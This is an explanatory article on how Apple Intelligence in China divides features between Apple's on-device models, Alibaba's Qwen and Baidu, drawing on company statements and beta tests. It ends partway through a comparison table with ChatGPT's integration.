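# How Apple Intelligence in China divides work between Apple's on-device models and Alibaba's Qwen

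## What is Apple testing in China, and what does a reader need to know first?

In the version of Apple Intelligence that Apple is testing in mainland China, Apple's own AI models run on the iPhone and do everyday jobs such as translating a conversation or removing a stranger from a photo. Qwen, a family of AI models from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, runs in data centres, where it answers questions that need wider knowledge and writes new text. Users choose whether to enable Qwen, and the phone asks for permission before it sends Qwen a question, a document or an image.

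Apple Intelligence is a set of generative AI features, which produce text, images or summaries, in Apple's operating systems, including iOS for the iPhone. Apple unveiled it in 2024 and launched it in the United States that October, according to 9to5Mac. Chinese iPhone owners waited about two years longer, largely because a public generative AI service in China has to register with the country's cyberspace regulator. Outside China, Siri can pass some questions to OpenAI's ChatGPT. Qwen fills that role in China, as the technology site ifanr explained in *刚刚，国行 Apple 智能官宣，但满血 SiriAI 还得等* (2026).

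Apple's account is the better starting point for understanding Qwen's role: Qwen is an optional extension to a system that works without it. The gaming site 3DM's *国行Apple智能官宣落地 接入阿里千问11月4日开启测试* (2026) carried the substance of Apple's Chinese announcement, which said that generative models built by Apple drive Apple Intelligence and that Apple has added support for Qwen to some of the experiences. 爱范儿 likewise reports that photo clean-up and live translation run entirely on the iPhone. Press coverage often overstates Qwen's share. Xinhua's *Alibaba's Qwen AI model to integrate into Apple Intelligence in landmark partnership* (2026) cites Wang Xiaojie, an AI expert at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, who called Qwen the "primary system-level AI backbone" of the Chinese version. MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026)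 credits Qwen, with some reported help from the search company Baidu, with powering even photo clean-up and live translation. Neither Wang nor MacDailyNews gives a basis for the broader claim, whereas Apple built the system.

### Models on the phone and models on servers

A model here is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. An on-device model is stored on the phone and runs on the phone's own chips. It can work without a connection, and the text or photo it handles need not leave the phone, but it has to be small. A server-side model (or cloud model) runs in a data centre, so the phone has to send the request over the network and wait for the reply. It can be many times larger and usually stores more knowledge, but the user's material goes to a computer that somebody else runs.

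Engineers measure a model's size in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts until the model's outputs are good. AFM 3 Core, one of the Apple Foundation Models that Apple announced in June 2026, has 3 billion of them, according to 爱范儿's *国行iPhone用上AI不远了，揭秘苹果如何打造“中国特供”模型* (2026). The number of parameters largely sets how much memory a model needs:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

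If the phone stores each parameter in 16 bits, a common format for such models, 3 billion parameters take up 6 gigabytes. That is a lot for a phone, whose memory must also hold the operating system and any open apps.

Quantization is the usual way round this problem. Engineers store each parameter in fewer bits, which means rounding it to one of a smaller set of values. With 4 bits there are only 16 possible values where 16 bits allow 65,536, and the same 3 billion parameters fit into 1.5 gigabytes. The rounding costs some accuracy, and much of the craft lies in keeping that loss small. (The arithmetic uses Apple's global model as its example. The size of the model on Chinese iPhones is a separate question.)

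Outside China, Apple Intelligence also has a middle option, Apple's own server system, called Private Cloud Compute. Apple designed it so that Apple cannot read or keep what users send. According to Apple (2025), many of the models run entirely on the device, and requests that need a larger model go to Private Cloud Compute. So a request from an iPhone in Canada may stay on the phone, go to Apple's servers, or go to ChatGPT with the user's consent. The Chinese version may not have this middle option. MacDailyNews writes that cloud requests in China go to local servers and not to Private Cloud Compute, but names no source. Apple's announcement, as 3DM carried it, covers Apple's models and Qwen but does not mention Private Cloud Compute, which is consistent with the MacDailyNews claim but does not confirm it.

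### The places where a user meets Qwen

Apple has put Qwen into only three parts of the system. One is Siri, Apple's assistant, which people use by speaking or typing. The Chinese release modestly improves Siri. Apple says it handles halting speech better and keeps track of context between requests, according to *iOS 27.3测试版上线，国行iPhone可体验苹果智能* (2026), a report from 凤凰网, the news site of the broadcaster Phoenix. Siri can also pass some requests to Qwen.

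Writing Tools rewrites, proofreads and summarises text the user has already written, in both Apple's apps and other companies' apps. It also includes "Compose with Qwen" (千问创作), which creates new content from a description. With Visual Intelligence, the user points the iPhone's camera at an object, a restaurant or a sign, and the phone identifies it, translates it or searches for it. Visual Intelligence has an "Ask Qwen" option, according to China Daily's *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December* (2026).

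"Siri AI" is the rebuilt assistant that Apple announced in June 2026 at WWDC, its annual developer conference. 爱范儿 describes an assistant that can see what is on the screen, search the user's photos, mail and messages for relevant details, and carry out tasks across several apps. Apple has said that the Chinese release does not include Siri AI or the other next-generation features from the conference, so the summer demonstrations of Siri AI don't show what iPhones in China will do this winter. Chinese users are therefore getting roughly the first generation of Apple Intelligence, though perhaps with better underlying models than the American launch had in 2024.

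"Qwen" is also ambiguous because Alibaba uses the name (千问, or 通义千问 for the models) for both its family of models and its assistant app. The integration lets Apple's Siri, Writing Tools and Visual Intelligence send requests to the models.

### Announcement, betas and release

Apple made its announcement on its Chinese newsroom site. MacRumors' news item on it, which appears alongside the site's *Apple Intelligence Finally Cleared to Launch in China* (2026), is timed at 2:45 pm Pacific on Friday 30 October 2026. It was already early on Saturday 31 October in Beijing, which is the date that TechNode's *Apple confirms Qwen integration for China AI rollout* (2026) and the Chinese press give for the same announcement. Alibaba announced its side of the partnership that Saturday. Apple's executive chairman Tim Cook had already told 爱范儿 in Shanghai on 15 October that the company had approval for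 the first features.

The first developer beta of iOS 27.3 followed on 4 November, Beijing time, according to TechNode's *Apple Intelligence enters developer beta in China with Qwen integration* (2026). Some American coverage gives the date as 3 November because of the time difference. A developer beta is a pre-release version that Apple offers to app developers to test their software against, and anything in it can change before the public release. The third beta came out around 1 December, two weeks after the second, according to 快科技's *苹果iOS 27.3 Beta 3发布！正式版本月登场 果粉心心念念的国行AI马上来* (2026).

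Apple plans to release iOS 27.3 to the public in December 2026. MacDailyNews still listed the release as scheduled on 2 December, and there was no sign in the first days of the month that it had come out. Observations of the Chinese version so far therefore come from beta software, and a prompt or menu that testers saw in November may look different in the finished release.

### Who can use it

The first release is for iPhones only. It covers the iPhone 15 Pro and 15 Pro Max, the iPhone 16 and later models, the iPhone Air, and the iPhone Duo, Apple's new folding phone. MacDailyNews's rule of thumb is any iPhone with the A17 Pro chip or a newer one. The hardware requirements are the same in the rest of the world. 爱范儿 says older phones are excluded because of their memory, which fits the arithmetic above. Both the device language and the Siri language must be Simplified Chinese or English.

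Separate rules determine whether a phone gets the Chinese version or the international one. According to Xinhua, users can get the Qwen feature if they bought their iPhone in China, or if the phone is in China and their Apple Account is also set to China. 爱范儿 adds a third case, a phone in mainland China with no Apple Account signed in, and reports that a phone on the Chinese version keeps that version when its owner travels abroad. An iPhone bought in Shenzhen would therefore still have Qwen in Paris, not ChatGPT. A visitor to Beijing with an iPhone bought outside China and a foreign Apple Account probably stays on the international version, although neither outlet says so explicitly.

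Owners of an iPad, a Mac or a Vision Pro headset have to wait. Apple says it will support other platforms once it has the necessary approvals, but it has given no date. In July, according to China Daily, Alibaba said Qwen would become part of Apple Intelligence in China on the iPhone, iPad, Mac and Vision Pro.

### Four grades of evidence

Apple has explained only part of how work is divided between its own models and Alibaba's. The rest has to come from beta testers, journalists' sources and inference, and some of this evidence is much more reliable than the rest.

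Company statements are usually the strongest evidence available. Apple and Alibaba know what they built, and a false statement about which features the product contains would be exposed within days of release. Statements about what users can't observe are weaker evidence. For example, Alibaba has said that it will not use requests or responses from the integration to train its models. This is some evidence, because Alibaba made the commitment publicly and would have to keep it, but nobody can check it with only an iPhone.

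A tester's observation is something a person saw on a phone running the beta, such as a permission prompt or a download. It is direct evidence of what the phone does, so it should probably outweigh a company's assurance that contradicts it. But it covers only one phone and one version of the software, and it doesn't show what happens on the server. If photo clean-up still works with the network off, that is good evidence that the feature runs on the phone. Failure offline is much weaker evidence that the feature needs a server, because the phone may not have finished downloading a model.

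Observers can also misinterpret what they accurately report. In spring 2026, users in China reported that Apple Intelligence had gone live on their iPhones, and 9to5Mac covered it as a possible launch. The features had appeared, but the journalist Mark Gurman then reported that Apple had switched them on by mistake while still waiting for approval, and had withdrawn them.

Press reports from unnamed sources rank lower, because readers cannot judge how much the sources know or what they want. The most important example is a Reuters report of 14 August 2026, which cited three people familiar with the matter. It said that Apple had trained a large language model specifically for China and had developed it with Alibaba, which supported the training. Neither company responded to Reuters' request for comment. 爱范儿, relaying the story, added that Reuters had not established what the model started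 from or whether it derives from Qwen. If the report is right, Apple's and Alibaba's models are less separate in origin than they look on the phone. The report is fairly strong for its kind, because it comes from a major news agency and cites three people. A claim with no stated source, like the one from MacDailyNews about local servers, deserves less trust.

Some claims about Apple Intelligence in China are inferences, which become less reliable the further they go beyond the known facts. Apple Intelligence and Alibaba's models have separate registration numbers with the Chinese authorities. From this, *国行Apple智能来了！能用哪些功能，哪些手机可升级，一文看懂* (2026), published by the review site 极果, concludes that the two companies' models exist side by side, at least for regulatory purposes. That qualification is right, since a registration number does not show which model handles a particular request. 爱范儿 went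 further beyond the facts when it used Apple's technical documents on its global models to sketch what the Chinese one might look like. The guess is sensible, because Apple has good reason to reuse a design that already runs on its phones, but it remains a guess until Apple publishes details or somebody examines the model on a Chinese iPhone.

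## Which features use Apple's models, and which use Qwen?

Apple's models mostly work on material already on the phone, while Qwen supplies outside knowledge and whole new texts or pictures. This division fits nearly every feature in the beta, but short suggested replies and custom emoji are exceptions, since they are new content that Apple's models probably make. A third company, the search firm Baidu, finds matching pictures when the user points the camera at something and taps "Search".

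Apple described the division in two sentences of its announcement, which 3DM carried. In one, Apple says its own generative models power Live Translation, Visual Intelligence, the photo tool Clean Up, Genmoji (emoji that the phone draws from a description), and rewriting, proofreading and summarising in Writing Tools. In the other, it adds Qwen to "some" Apple Intelligence experiences, namely Siri, Writing Tools and Visual Intelligence. Writing Tools and Visual Intelligence appear in both sentences, so a feature's name alone doesn't show which company's model it uses. On the day of the announcement, 极果 pointed out that Apple had not said which steps inside these features use Qwen and which use Apple's own models, or where the processing happens.

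News reports fill part of the gap. According to *iPhone 国行 AI 真的来了，千问成为 Siri 新搭档* (2026), from the site ifanr (爱范儿), Apple's own models supply the basic features, such as writing, photo editing and live translation, and all of these run on the device. ifanr then published two hands-on tests of the beta, one on 4 November by its AI channel APPSO and one on 5 November. Most of the observations below come from those two tests, so much of the public evidence about the beta depends on one publisher and very few phones.

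Answers marked "inferred" in the table come from a general statement or from how the feature behaves. Nobody has stated or tested them for that specific feature.

| Feature | Whose model | Where it runs | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading, rewriting and summarising text | Apple | iPhone | Company statement for the model; press report for the place |
| Compose with Qwen: new text | Alibaba (Qwen) | Cloud | Company statement for the model; press report for the place |
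| Compose with Qwen: new images | Alibaba; probably its Wanxiang image model (inferred) | Cloud (inferred) | Company statement for the supplier; inference for the exact model and the place |
| Siri commands, such as setting an alarm | Apple (inferred) | iPhone | Press report for the place; inference for the model |
| Siri knowledge questions and planning | Alibaba (Qwen) | Cloud | Company statement and testers' observations for the model; press report for the place |
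| Questions to Siri about photos, PDFs and presentations | Alibaba (Qwen) (inferred) | Cloud (inferred) | Company statement for the Mac only; inference for the iPhone |
| Visual Intelligence: "Ask" | Alibaba (Qwen) | Cloud | Company statement and testers' observations for the model; press report for the place |
| Visual Intelligence: "Translate" | Not disclosed; probably Apple (inferred) | Not disclosed; probably iPhone (inferred) | Inference |
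| Visual Intelligence: "Search" | Baidu by default, or an installed app that offers visual search | Cloud (inferred) | Testers' observations for the supplier; inference for the place |
| Clean Up | Apple | iPhone | Company statement for the model; press report for the place |
| Photo search in everyday language | Apple (inferred) | iPhone (inferred) | Inference |
| Memory movies | Apple (inferred) | iPhone (inferred) | Inference |
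| Live Translation | Apple | iPhone | Company statement for the model; press report and a tester's observation for the place |
| Mail, notification and call summaries | Apple (inferred) | iPhone (inferred) | Inference |
| Smart Reply | Apple (inferred) | iPhone (inferred) | Inference |
| Genmoji | Apple | iPhone (inferred) | Company statement for the model; inference for the place |

### Rewriting text and creating text

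Writing Tools contains two functions with different suppliers, so the common summary that Qwen does the text generation is too broad.

One function can proofread or summarise text the user has selected, rewrite it in a friendly, professional or concise tone, or turn it into key points, a list or a table. Apple attributes the rewriting, proofreading and summarising to its own models. This is also text generation, since a model that rewrites an email produces every word of the new version. When 爱范儿 tried the function on a curt message to a colleague whose proposal was three days late, even the friendly version read stiffly. The function worked wherever the tester found a text box, including in the messaging and office apps WeChat, Feishu and DingTalk.

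Compose with Qwen, the other function, can produce articles, emails and images. The two functions can be given nearly the same task, and what the user taps determines which one handles it. The APPSO channel of ifanr (爱范儿) gave Compose a blunt complaint to a boss about impossible targets and asked for a tactful work report that kept the main demand. ifanr also mentions turning a personal introduction into a classical Chinese poem with five characters to a line. Both tasks start from existing text and could pass for rewriting, but Qwen does them because the user chose Compose. For someone with a confidential draft, the choice of function therefore matters more than whether the text is new.

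The broad summary probably comes partly from Alibaba's July statement. According to 字母榜's *苹果智能入华，阿里百度赢麻* (2026), the statement described Qwen as an underlying AI capability that would provide text and image understanding, content generation and conversations over several turns. Qwen does do all of this once it receives a request. But Alibaba did not explain how the cooperation would work, so a reader could easily conclude that every feature that understands or generates text would use Qwen.

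The beta also seems to contradict an earlier report. According to *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026), a MacRumors item on the site ChinaTechNews, Bloomberg reported on 14 October that text generation tools in the Chinese release would be limited. The beta, released three weeks later, has a function that writes whole articles from a description. If Bloomberg meant that Chinese users would get no tool for creating text from scratch, its report is out of date.

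A narrower reading fits both: the Chinese writing tools are limited compared with those sold elsewhere. In the Chinese release, users can create long texts only through Qwen, which they have to enable and then reach through Compose or by asking Siri a question. Apple's feature list for other markets offers Writing Tools to "users without Siri AI writing support", which implies that the rebuilt Siri does the writing for everyone else. Chinese users don't have access to that support. This is probably what Bloomberg meant by "limited", although the relayed version is too short to be sure.

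### Siri commands and Siri questions

Siri carries out simple requests itself. APPSO's tester asked for an alarm at 7:00, then changed the time to 8:30 and added a label in the same request, and Siri understood the final version. In 爱范儿's test the next day, Siri handled plain settings commands and simple everyday questions, but roundabout phrasing confused it and it could not do two tasks from one sentence. The tester concluded that Siri was no better at controlling the phone than before.

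新浪网's *国行苹果AI测试* (2026), which carries a report by the financial newspaper STAR Market Daily, says that the phone processes simple tasks locally, but not that it uses one of Apple's new generative models to do so. Siri could set alarms long before Apple had such models, and the older software may still do part of the job. So the table's "Apple (inferred)" label is safe as a claim about whose software handles a command, but less safe as a claim about the kind of model. A task processed locally may also need outside data. For example, the phone can work out by itself that the user is asking about tomorrow's weather, but it still has to fetch the forecast.

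Siri sends harder questions to Qwen. When 爱范儿 asked it to plan a four-day trip to Jiuzhaigou, a nature reserve in Sichuan, Siri requested permission to use Qwen and gave no answer when the tester refused. Apple may well have an on-device model that could write a rough itinerary, but the beta does not use one as a fallback, so this kind of planning is available only through Qwen.

After the tester gave permission, an itinerary appeared in seven or eight seconds. It had so little detail that the tester thought it far worse than the answer Alibaba's own Qwen app gives to the same question. One question on the first beta is weak evidence about general quality, but it suggests that using Qwen through Siri is not equivalent to using the Qwen app, even though Alibaba supplies both.

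Some requests still lead to the Qwen app. When APPSO asked for the price of a flight from Guangzhou to Shanghai, Siri displayed Qwen's answer with an option to continue in the app. 爱范儿 reports that users can also switch to the app to shop, send a parcel or plan a trip, because it connects to services such as the shopping site Taobao, the courier SF Express and the transport company Hello. In the Chinese release, Siri cannot complete an order across several apps, so where Chinese users get something similar, they get it outside Apple Intelligence, from Alibaba's app and its connected services.

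It is less clear which model handles questions about photos, PDFs and presentations. 凤凰网 mentions them in the same sentence as the requests that Siri passes to Qwen, while 极果 lists them as a separate ability after the Qwen requests. Neither says which model reads the file. The best evidence is a guide for Mac users that Apple put on its Chinese website in August. According to ifanr's *国行苹果 AI 现身官网* (2026), Apple wrote there that Siri can use Qwen for deeper answers to certain requests, such as analyzing photos and documents. Baptista described the same guide for Reuters.

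Apple soon withdrew the guide and published no equivalent for the iPhone or iPad at the time, as MacRumors' *Apple Briefly Posts China Guide for Connecting Siri to Qwen AI* (2026) noted. Apple's statement was therefore about a different device, but the iPhone probably works the same way. The guide's two Qwen functions, fuller answers in Siri and composition in Writing Tools, both appeared in the iPhone beta, and APPSO presents questions about files as part of the Qwen integration. Asking Siri about a sensitive PDF may therefore mean sending it to Qwen, so users have good reason to read the permission prompt.

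### The three buttons of Visual Intelligence

Visual Intelligence opens when the user holds down the iPhone's camera button. APPSO found three options at the bottom of the screen, from left to right: "Ask", "Translate" and "Search". At least two companies other than Apple are behind these options, though they look like variations on one feature.

"Ask" sends what the camera sees to Qwen along with a question, and the user gets an answer in words. In APPSO's example, the user points the camera at an English menu and asks which dishes would suit somebody who doesn't eat seafood. To answer, a model has to read the menu, infer what each dish contains and rule out those with seafood. 爱范儿 suggests photographing a skincare product and asking what its main ingredients are for.

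"Search" looks for similar pictures. By default it uses Baidu's image search, which returns matching images from the web, but both tests found that apps on the phone can supply the results instead. With the shopping app Dewu installed, the user can choose it from a list of search services and see similar goods on sale there. 爱范儿's tester also saw Guitar Wiz, a little-known app for looking up guitar chords, in the list, and concluded that Apple has probably opened an interface that any developer can use. This is a reasonable guess, since Apple is unlikely to have made a special arrangement for a chord app.

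It is therefore imprecise to say that Qwen does visual search. Qwen interprets a picture and answers questions about it, while the button actually labelled "Search" leads to Baidu or another app. Somebody who photographs a pair of trainers and asks what they are made of is using Alibaba's model. If the same person taps "Search" to find the same trainers elsewhere, the picture goes to Baidu, or to Dewu if the user has picked it. (The tests do not spell out where the matching happens, but comparing a photo with millions of web images or shop listings is a job for a server.)

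Neither Apple nor the testers have named a supplier for "Translate", which translates the foreign text in view. Apple is the most likely candidate. It lists Visual Intelligence among the features that its own models drive, and translation is the obvious remaining part, since "Ask" uses Qwen and "Search" uses Baidu. The phone also already has on-device translation for Live Translation. However, ifanr's article of 31 October says that Visual Intelligence uses Qwen and Baidu's image search, and the same sentence mentions translating, reading aloud and summarising text in the real world. Taken literally, this would mean that one of the Chinese companies handles translation, but the sentence reads more like a quick list of capabilities than a statement about suppliers, so it is weak evidence. An offline test with the language files installed would be much better evidence.

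Baidu's role is much smaller than earlier reports suggested. In 2025, BGR's *Apple Intelligence Will Launch In China With Alibaba's New AI Model* said that Baidu would manage all of Visual Intelligence. In July 2026, 9to5Mac relayed a Reuters report in which an unnamed source said that Apple's services in China would use models from both Baidu and Alibaba. According to 字母榜, Baidu confirmed at that time that it was working with Apple on Chinese-language features, mainly for Siri and visual search. 字母榜 also reported that the iOS 27 beta contained code named "Baidu Visual Search".

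Baidu's visual search arrived, but the tests have not shown Baidu playing a role in Siri. The questions that Siri passed on went to Qwen. Baidu could still be doing something that users don't see, or Apple could have dropped the plan to use it in Siri. When Apple announced the release, 爱范儿 already described Baidu's job as mainly image search.

字母榜 also relayed a claim from foreign media that Qwen would handle about 65% of tasks and Baidu about 35%. That split is hard to reconcile with the beta because it leaves nothing for Apple's own models, which run most of the features in the table. 字母榜 does not say what counts as a task or who counted them. The figures may have described a plan for dividing the work that Apple gives to Chinese partners, but they don't show how Apple Intelligence as a whole divides its work.

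### Photos, translation, summaries and emoji

The evidence that a feature uses Apple's models is strongest for Live Translation. Apple lists it among the features its models power, and 爱范儿 found that each language needs a download of about 2 gigabytes before first use. A feature that sent speech to a server probably wouldn't need that much data on the phone. In 爱范儿's test, translations arrived in under a second and were accurate enough for an everyday conversation. Live Translation works in Phone, FaceTime and Messages, including texts from Android phones, and through some AirPods.

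The evidence on Clean Up is nearly as clear. ifanr reports that it uses three specialised models to recognise the object, find its edges and fill in the background, and that the photo does not go to the cloud. In tests, it neatly removed distant objects with clear outlines against a plain background, but left a blurred patch on grass and cobblestones. When APPSO removed a bicycle next to some flowers, the edges of the petals looked wrong. Neither test mentions trying Clean Up offline, so the claim that it runs on the phone relies on press reports of Apple's design, which agree with each other.

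Photo search finds pictures from a typed description, such as a pet's name and "on the grass". Memory movies are short films that the phone assembles from the user's photos and videos to match a description. On 4 November APPSO could not find either feature in the beta. A likely explanation, from 爱范儿's article the next day, is that the phone first has to build an index, a searchable record of what the library contains, which can take one or two days. If so, APPSO tested too early. MacDailyNews still listed photo search as part of the release on 2 December.

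The wait also suggests that the phone does the work itself. 爱范儿 links the wait to the many features that depend on on-device models, and a phone processing thousands of photos while idle would cause such a delay. This isn't proof, because a server could also need time to process a large library. But neither Apple nor Alibaba has said that Qwen appears in the Photos app, and it would be strange for either company not to mention uploading whole photo libraries to Alibaba.

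Apple lists summaries of mail, notifications and calls without saying which model produces them. It also doesn't say which model moves urgent emails and notifications to the top, or which one runs the focus mode that lets only urgent notifications through. APPSO tried the call summary on a mock conversation in which two people planned a dinner, considered hotpot and then Sichuan food, and settled on a Cantonese restaurant because a friend doesn't eat spicy food. The summary picked out the useful information from the changes of mind and small talk. The test shows that the feature works, but a good summary doesn't reveal which company's model wrote it.

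The better argument that Apple's own models write the summaries concerns consent. Notification summaries appear on the lock screen without the user asking for them. If Qwen wrote them, the phone would have to send Alibaba a stream of private messages, and it could hardly ask permission for each one. Apple has promised users control over what goes to Qwen, so these summaries almost have to come from Apple's own models. The argument is weaker for summaries that the user requests with a tap, as in Mail, because the phone could ask permission then. But if it did, testers should have seen a prompt, and neither test describes one for summaries.

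Smart Reply, which suggests short answers in Mail and Messages, probably uses Apple's own model. The phone has to read the incoming message before it can suggest a reply, and Apple has connected Qwen only to Siri, Writing Tools and Visual Intelligence. Smart Reply would then be an exception to a strict reading of "Qwen creates, Apple edits", because it writes new text. The published tests include little about Smart Reply, so this is an inference.

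Genmoji also creates something new, such as APPSO's panda in glowing sunglasses with an iced coffee, but Apple does name its own models as the ones behind this feature. The only reason for doubt is that the network permits for recent Chinese iPhones list three registered models: Apple Intelligence, Qwen and Alibaba's image generator, Tongyi Wanxiang. Wanxiang has an obvious use in Compose with Qwen, which can produce pictures, and nothing links it to Genmoji. The only evidence that Genmoji runs on the phone is ifanr's general statement that all the basic features do.

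### What the Chinese release leaves out

The largest omission is Siri AI, the rebuilt assistant that Apple's *WWDC26* (2026) presented as "an entirely new version of Siri". In July, ifanr's testers tried it on American iPhones. Their article, republished by 虎嗅 as *苹果AI用起来怎么样？* (2026), reports that Siri AI could carry out compound commands across apps, with occasional interface bugs, whereas Siri in the Chinese beta could not handle two tasks in one sentence.

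Siri AI runs on the third generation of Apple Foundation Models, which Apple developed with Google. Two of them, AFM 3 Core and the 20-billion-parameter AFM 3 Core Advanced, run on devices. The larger AFM 3 Cloud and AFM 3 Cloud Pro run on servers, as does ADM 3 Cloud, which generates images. 虎嗅 reports that these three run on Apple's servers, while 9to5Mac reports that the server work happens either in Apple's Private Cloud Compute or on machines that Google provides for Apple's exclusive use. 新浪网 reports that Apple rebuilt Siri on Gemini, Google's family of models. This is probably the same arrangement, in which Apple puts its own name on models that contain Google's technology.

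The Chinese release lacks the optional chatbot and also appears to lack these server models, so a request that is too hard for the phone goes to Qwen.

When Apple presented Siri AI again in September, it listed Simplified Chinese among the 16 supported languages but marked Siri AI as unavailable in mainland China, according to 快科技's *苹果全新Siri AI发布* (2026). Language is therefore not the obstacle. Siri AI is also unavailable in the European Union for now, according to Hüber's *Qwen-Chatbot*.

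The dedicated Siri app is also missing in China, according to 凤凰网, which cites MacRumors. Elsewhere, iPhone owners get the app together with Siri AI, though they had to join a waiting list for both when iOS 27 launched in September. The same version of iOS can therefore be quite different in China and in other countries. Hardy (2026) reported in *Siri AI opens to third-party apps in iOS 27.3 beta* that the beta, which brought the first Apple Intelligence features to China, also let developers outside China connect their apps to Siri AI.

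Bloomberg's October report also said that the Chinese release omits Image Playground, Apple's image generation tool, and includes an older version of Genmoji. Outside China, the current version of Apple Intelligence uses ADM 3 Cloud as its server-side image model. That model probably powers Image Playground and perhaps the newer Genmoji, though 虎嗅 says only that it generates images. Chinese users can still generate images from a description through Compose with Qwen, which makes Alibaba's image generator the one built into their iPhones for anything other than emoji.

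## What happens when a request goes to Qwen?

Users must switch on the integration and sign in before a question can reach Qwen. Siri then asks for permission before the phone sends the question to Alibaba's servers, and the answer appears on the screen without the user opening another app. In other countries, people can use ChatGPT through Siri without an account. It is still unclear whether Chinese users can turn off the permission prompt.

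### From the first setting to the answer

Users choose whether to switch Qwen on. They can then sign in and use it in Siri, Writing Tools and Visual Intelligence, according to *实测苹果智能Beta* (徐, 2026), a hands-on Yangtse Evening Post report on the first day of the beta. A single setup therefore seems to cover all three.

According to 凤凰网's report of Apple's announcement, users can sign in with a Qwen account or through Sign in with Apple. Sign in with Apple uses their existing Apple Account, so they don't need a new password. 爱范儿 reports that users can combine it with Hide My Email, which gives Alibaba a substitute address that forwards to the real one. People who sign in with a Qwen account can see their past requests in the Qwen app.

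People who already use the Qwen app may like having their Siri questions in the same history, but Sign in with Apple with a hidden email address is better for keeping them separate. Neither option is fully anonymous, since Alibaba can presumably still tell which requests come from the same login.

Next, a pop-up asks for the user's consent before the phone uses Qwen's cloud service for complex questions or for writing, according to the STAR Market Daily report on 新浪网. In 爱范儿's Jiuzhaigou test, Siri gave no answer without permission, which shows that the pop-up controls whether Qwen answers.

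徐, however, writes that Siri "immediately" (随即) called on Qwen when asked how to sleep better, and doesn't mention a prompt. The reporter may have thought a tap too minor to include, or the phone may not ask every time. One sentence in a newspaper is weak evidence against two accounts that do describe a prompt, so Siri probably asks by default.

Outside China, users can turn off the equivalent prompt with a switch called Confirm Requests, which lets Siri send questions to ChatGPT automatically, according to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*. The switch is unavailable to people who use Siri AI, but the Chinese release has the older Siri, which has the switch elsewhere. A Chinese version of the switch is therefore plausible but has not been publicly confirmed. Even if it exists, it might not cover files, since OpenAI told users in an earlier version of its help page that Siri would always ask before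 sending a file to ChatGPT.

### A menu and an alarm

Suppose a user in a restaurant wants to know which dishes on an English menu would suit a friend who doesn't eat seafood. The user opens Visual Intelligence with the camera button, the Action button on the side of the phone or Control Center, points the camera at the menu and chooses to ask Qwen. The phone has to send both the picture and the question, because Qwen needs the dishes as well as the restriction. The suggestions then appear on the screen.

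In Visual Intelligence, the user chooses Qwen by tapping a button, so Siri doesn't have to decide. The STAR Market Daily report gives Siri questions and Writing Tools as examples of when the consent pop-up appears, but not Visual Intelligence. Apple may treat the tap as permission, or it may also show a prompt.

Qwen's only information about the restaurant's dishes is what is on the menu. If the kitchen puts anchovies in a salad dressing and the menu doesn't mention them, Qwen can at best guess from the usual recipe. A friend with an allergy can use the answer to narrow the choices before asking the waiter.

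In APPSO's test, the tester moved the alarm from 7:00 to 8:30 within one request. That request takes a different route. Siri has to recognise the words, work out that the second time replaces the first, and give the Clock app one time and one label. It doesn't need facts about the world or have to compose any text.

Siri almost certainly sets the alarm without Qwen, though APPSO doesn't say so outright. APPSO presents the corrected alarm as an improvement in Siri itself, introduces Qwen only afterwards, and reports that Siri answers simple questions directly. Apple and Alibaba's announcements about the integration also cover only answers and content, not operating the phone. Repeating the request with Qwen switched off would show for certain whether the alarm depends on it.

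### How Siri decides to offer Qwen

Apple has not disclosed the rule for sending requests to Qwen. Its announcement refers only to "certain requests" (特定请求). 爱范儿 writes that Siri can hand over a question when it determines that Qwen is better suited to answer it, but does not explain how Siri determines this. OpenAI was no more specific about ChatGPT, which it said Siri could use "when that might be helpful for certain requests".

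The prompt appears before the question goes to Alibaba, so Apple's software has to make the choice without Qwen's help. It could do this on the phone or on one of Apple's servers.

Testers' examples give a rough idea of which requests go to Qwen. Siri handled the alarm, plain settings commands and simple everyday questions itself, and used Qwen for the trip to Jiuzhaigou, the price of a flight and the advice about sleep. Siri probably uses Qwen when it has no function of its own that can produce the answer, as with a holiday itinerary. Length and complicated phrasing probably don't determine the choice, since the sleep question is short and plainly worded.

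At least two designs would produce this pattern:

- Siri first looks for a matching function of its own and offers Qwen only if it finds none.
- A small model sorts every question by the kind of answer it needs, and may choose Qwen even when Siri could give a basic answer itself.

A tester could try to work out when Siri offers Qwen by making borderline requests, such as asking for tomorrow's weather and what to wear in it. The examples published so far are too few and too clear-cut to reveal the rule. Until Apple explains it, users can't reliably predict when Siri will offer Qwen, which makes the prompt more useful.

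### From an answer to the Qwen app

For many questions, the exchange ends when the answer appears. A user who wants to buy something, send a parcel or arrange travel continues in Alibaba's Qwen app. 徐 found that tapping the Qwen logo opens the app and that the conversation carries over automatically. According to 爱范儿, the shared history is tied to Qwen accounts, so someone who used Sign in with Apple may have to sign in to the app the same way before the conversation appears.

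When asked the sleep question through Siri, Qwen gave general advice. In the app, according to 徐, it can also use the user's earlier sleep records, exercise and habits to draw up a personal plan. The article doesn't include an actual plan, so the evidence for this feature is weaker than the evidence for the working link between Siri and the app.

In Xu's other example, a user sees a guest's outfit on a variety show and asks Siri about the brand. The user then moves to the app, where Qwen searches Taobao and other platforms for the same clothes for the user to order. Users reach the app's parcel and travel services the same way.

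Unlike answering a question, placing an order requires a shop account, a delivery address and a payment. Siri in the Chinese release can't complete such an order, so the user leaves Apple's software when the request starts to involve money or goods.

Alibaba said in July that Apple users would not have to switch between apps to use Qwen, according to 每日经济新闻's *苹果官宣Mac接入阿里千问AI* (2026). In the beta, this is true for answers and writing but not for shopping.

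### How the arrangement compares with ChatGPT's

Apple has given Qwen the place that ChatGPT occupies in other countries. In *苹果选择千问，阿里AI拿到大结果*, 王智远 (2026) points out that the writing function's name changed from "Compose with ChatGPT" to "Compose with Qwen". He concludes that Apple kept one slot for an outside model and filled it with a local supplier.

The steps are similar too, but some details differ. The ChatGPT column below follows Apple's current guide and OpenAI's help page, except where marked.

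| Step | ChatGPT outside China | Qwen in the Chinese beta |
|---|---|---|
| Switching it on | Optional | Optional |
| Signing in | Optional | Required, with a Qwen account or Sign in with Apple |
| Request history | Saved to ChatGPT only if the user signs in | Visible in the Qwen app if the user signs in with a Qwen account |
| How a Siri question gets there | Siri can suggest ChatGPT; with Siri AI, the user has to ask for it | Siri can suggest Qwen |
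| Permission prompt | On by default | Apparently on by default |
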